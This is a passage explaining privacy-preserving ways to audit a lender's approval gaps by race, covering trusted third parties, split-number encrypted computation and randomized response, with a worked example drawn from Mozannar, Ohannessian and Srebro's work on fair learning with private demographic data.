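The simplest way to collect labels without giving them to the lender is through a trusted third party. Applicants would tell an independent organization their race, the lender would send it the decisions, and the organization would publish only each group's approval rate. Applicants have to trust the organization to keep their labels safe, and even the approval rates can reveal an individual's race. If the lender can request the rates with and without one applicant, it can compare them to work out that applicant's group.

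Encrypted computation removes the need for any one organization to hold the labels. Suppose Dana's label is 1 because she belongs to group a, and it would be 0 if she did not. Her phone picks a random number from 0 to 999, such as 617, and then a second number, 384, so that the two add up to 1 if we ignore the thousands. It sends one number to the lender and the other to the auditor, and neither learns anything from the number it receives. Each of them adds up its numbers for all the approved applicants. When they add the two totals together and again drop the thousands, they get the number of approved applicants in group a. This works for up to 999 people, and a larger audit would use larger numbers.

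The lender and auditor must not pool their individual numbers, or they could recover every label. In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) note that other researchers have used encrypted computation to train fair models, but that it does not stop the finished result from leaking information about individuals. For example, someone who asked for totals with and without one person could still work out that person's group.

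### Recovering a gap from deliberately noisy labels

With randomized response, applicants don't have to trust anyone with their true label. Dana privately flips a coin and reports her real group if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she flips again and reports group a for heads or group b for tails. Her report is correct 75% of the time, and she can always attribute it to the coin.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 6,000 from group a and 4,000 from group b. It approves 70% of a and 50% of b, a gap of 20 percentage points. On average, the reports would look like this.

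| | Reported a | Reported b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 3,650 | 2,550 | 6,200 |
| Approval rate | 66.4% | 56.7% | 62.0% |

Taken at face value, the reports show a gap of only 9.7 points, because each reported group includes many people from the other. But the auditor knows exactly how often the coins produce a false report. The number of people reported as a is 75% of the true members of a plus 25% of everyone else, so

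true number in a = (number reported as a − 0.25 × total) / 0.5.

This gives (5,500 − 2,500) / 0.5 = 6,000 members of group a among all applicants, and (3,650 − 1,550) / 0.5 = 4,200 among approved applicants. Group a's approval rate is therefore 4,200 / 6,000 = 70%. The remaining 2,000 approvals went to the 4,000 members of b, a rate of 50%. The auditor has recovered the 20-point gap without learning anyone's group for certain.

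Unlike BISG's errors, these are unrelated to applicants' income, address or chance of approval. Mozannar and colleagues show that if the approval rule doesn't use the noisy labels, the true gap is zero exactly when the gap in the noisy labels is zero. This holds for the underlying rates, but in any actual sample the two gaps will differ somewhat by chance.

Noisy labels make the estimate less precise. With true labels for these 10,000 applicants, the auditor would know the gap to within about 1.9 points either way, at 95% confidence. With the noisy labels, the margin is about 4 points, and she would need roughly four times as many applicants to match the precision of true labels. If reports were correct only 55% of the time, she would need more than 100 times as many.

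More groups make this worse. In Mozannar and colleagues' version, with k groups, each person reports the truth with probability

e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε),

and otherwise reports one of the other groups at random. The number ε limits how much a report can reveal. In the coin example e^ε is 3, meaning that any report is at most three times as likely from one group as from another. With five groups and the same protection, only 43% of reports would be true.

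The protection isn't complete either. In the example, 40% of applicants belong to group b, but 67% of those who report b do, so a report still reveals something about an applicant's group. If Dana flipped new coins for every loan application, a lender with enough of her reports could work out her group, so her phone should store the first report and reuse it. If software flips the coins for her, she also has to trust that it flips them fairly and doesn't send her true answer to anyone.

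Applicants may still lie or refuse to take part, and the formula can't correct for either. Mozannar and colleagues leave aside whether the law would allow such a system. Even a noisy answer gives the lender information about race, so a personal-loan company would probably need one of the Regulation B exceptions described earlier, such as a self-test, to collect the reports.
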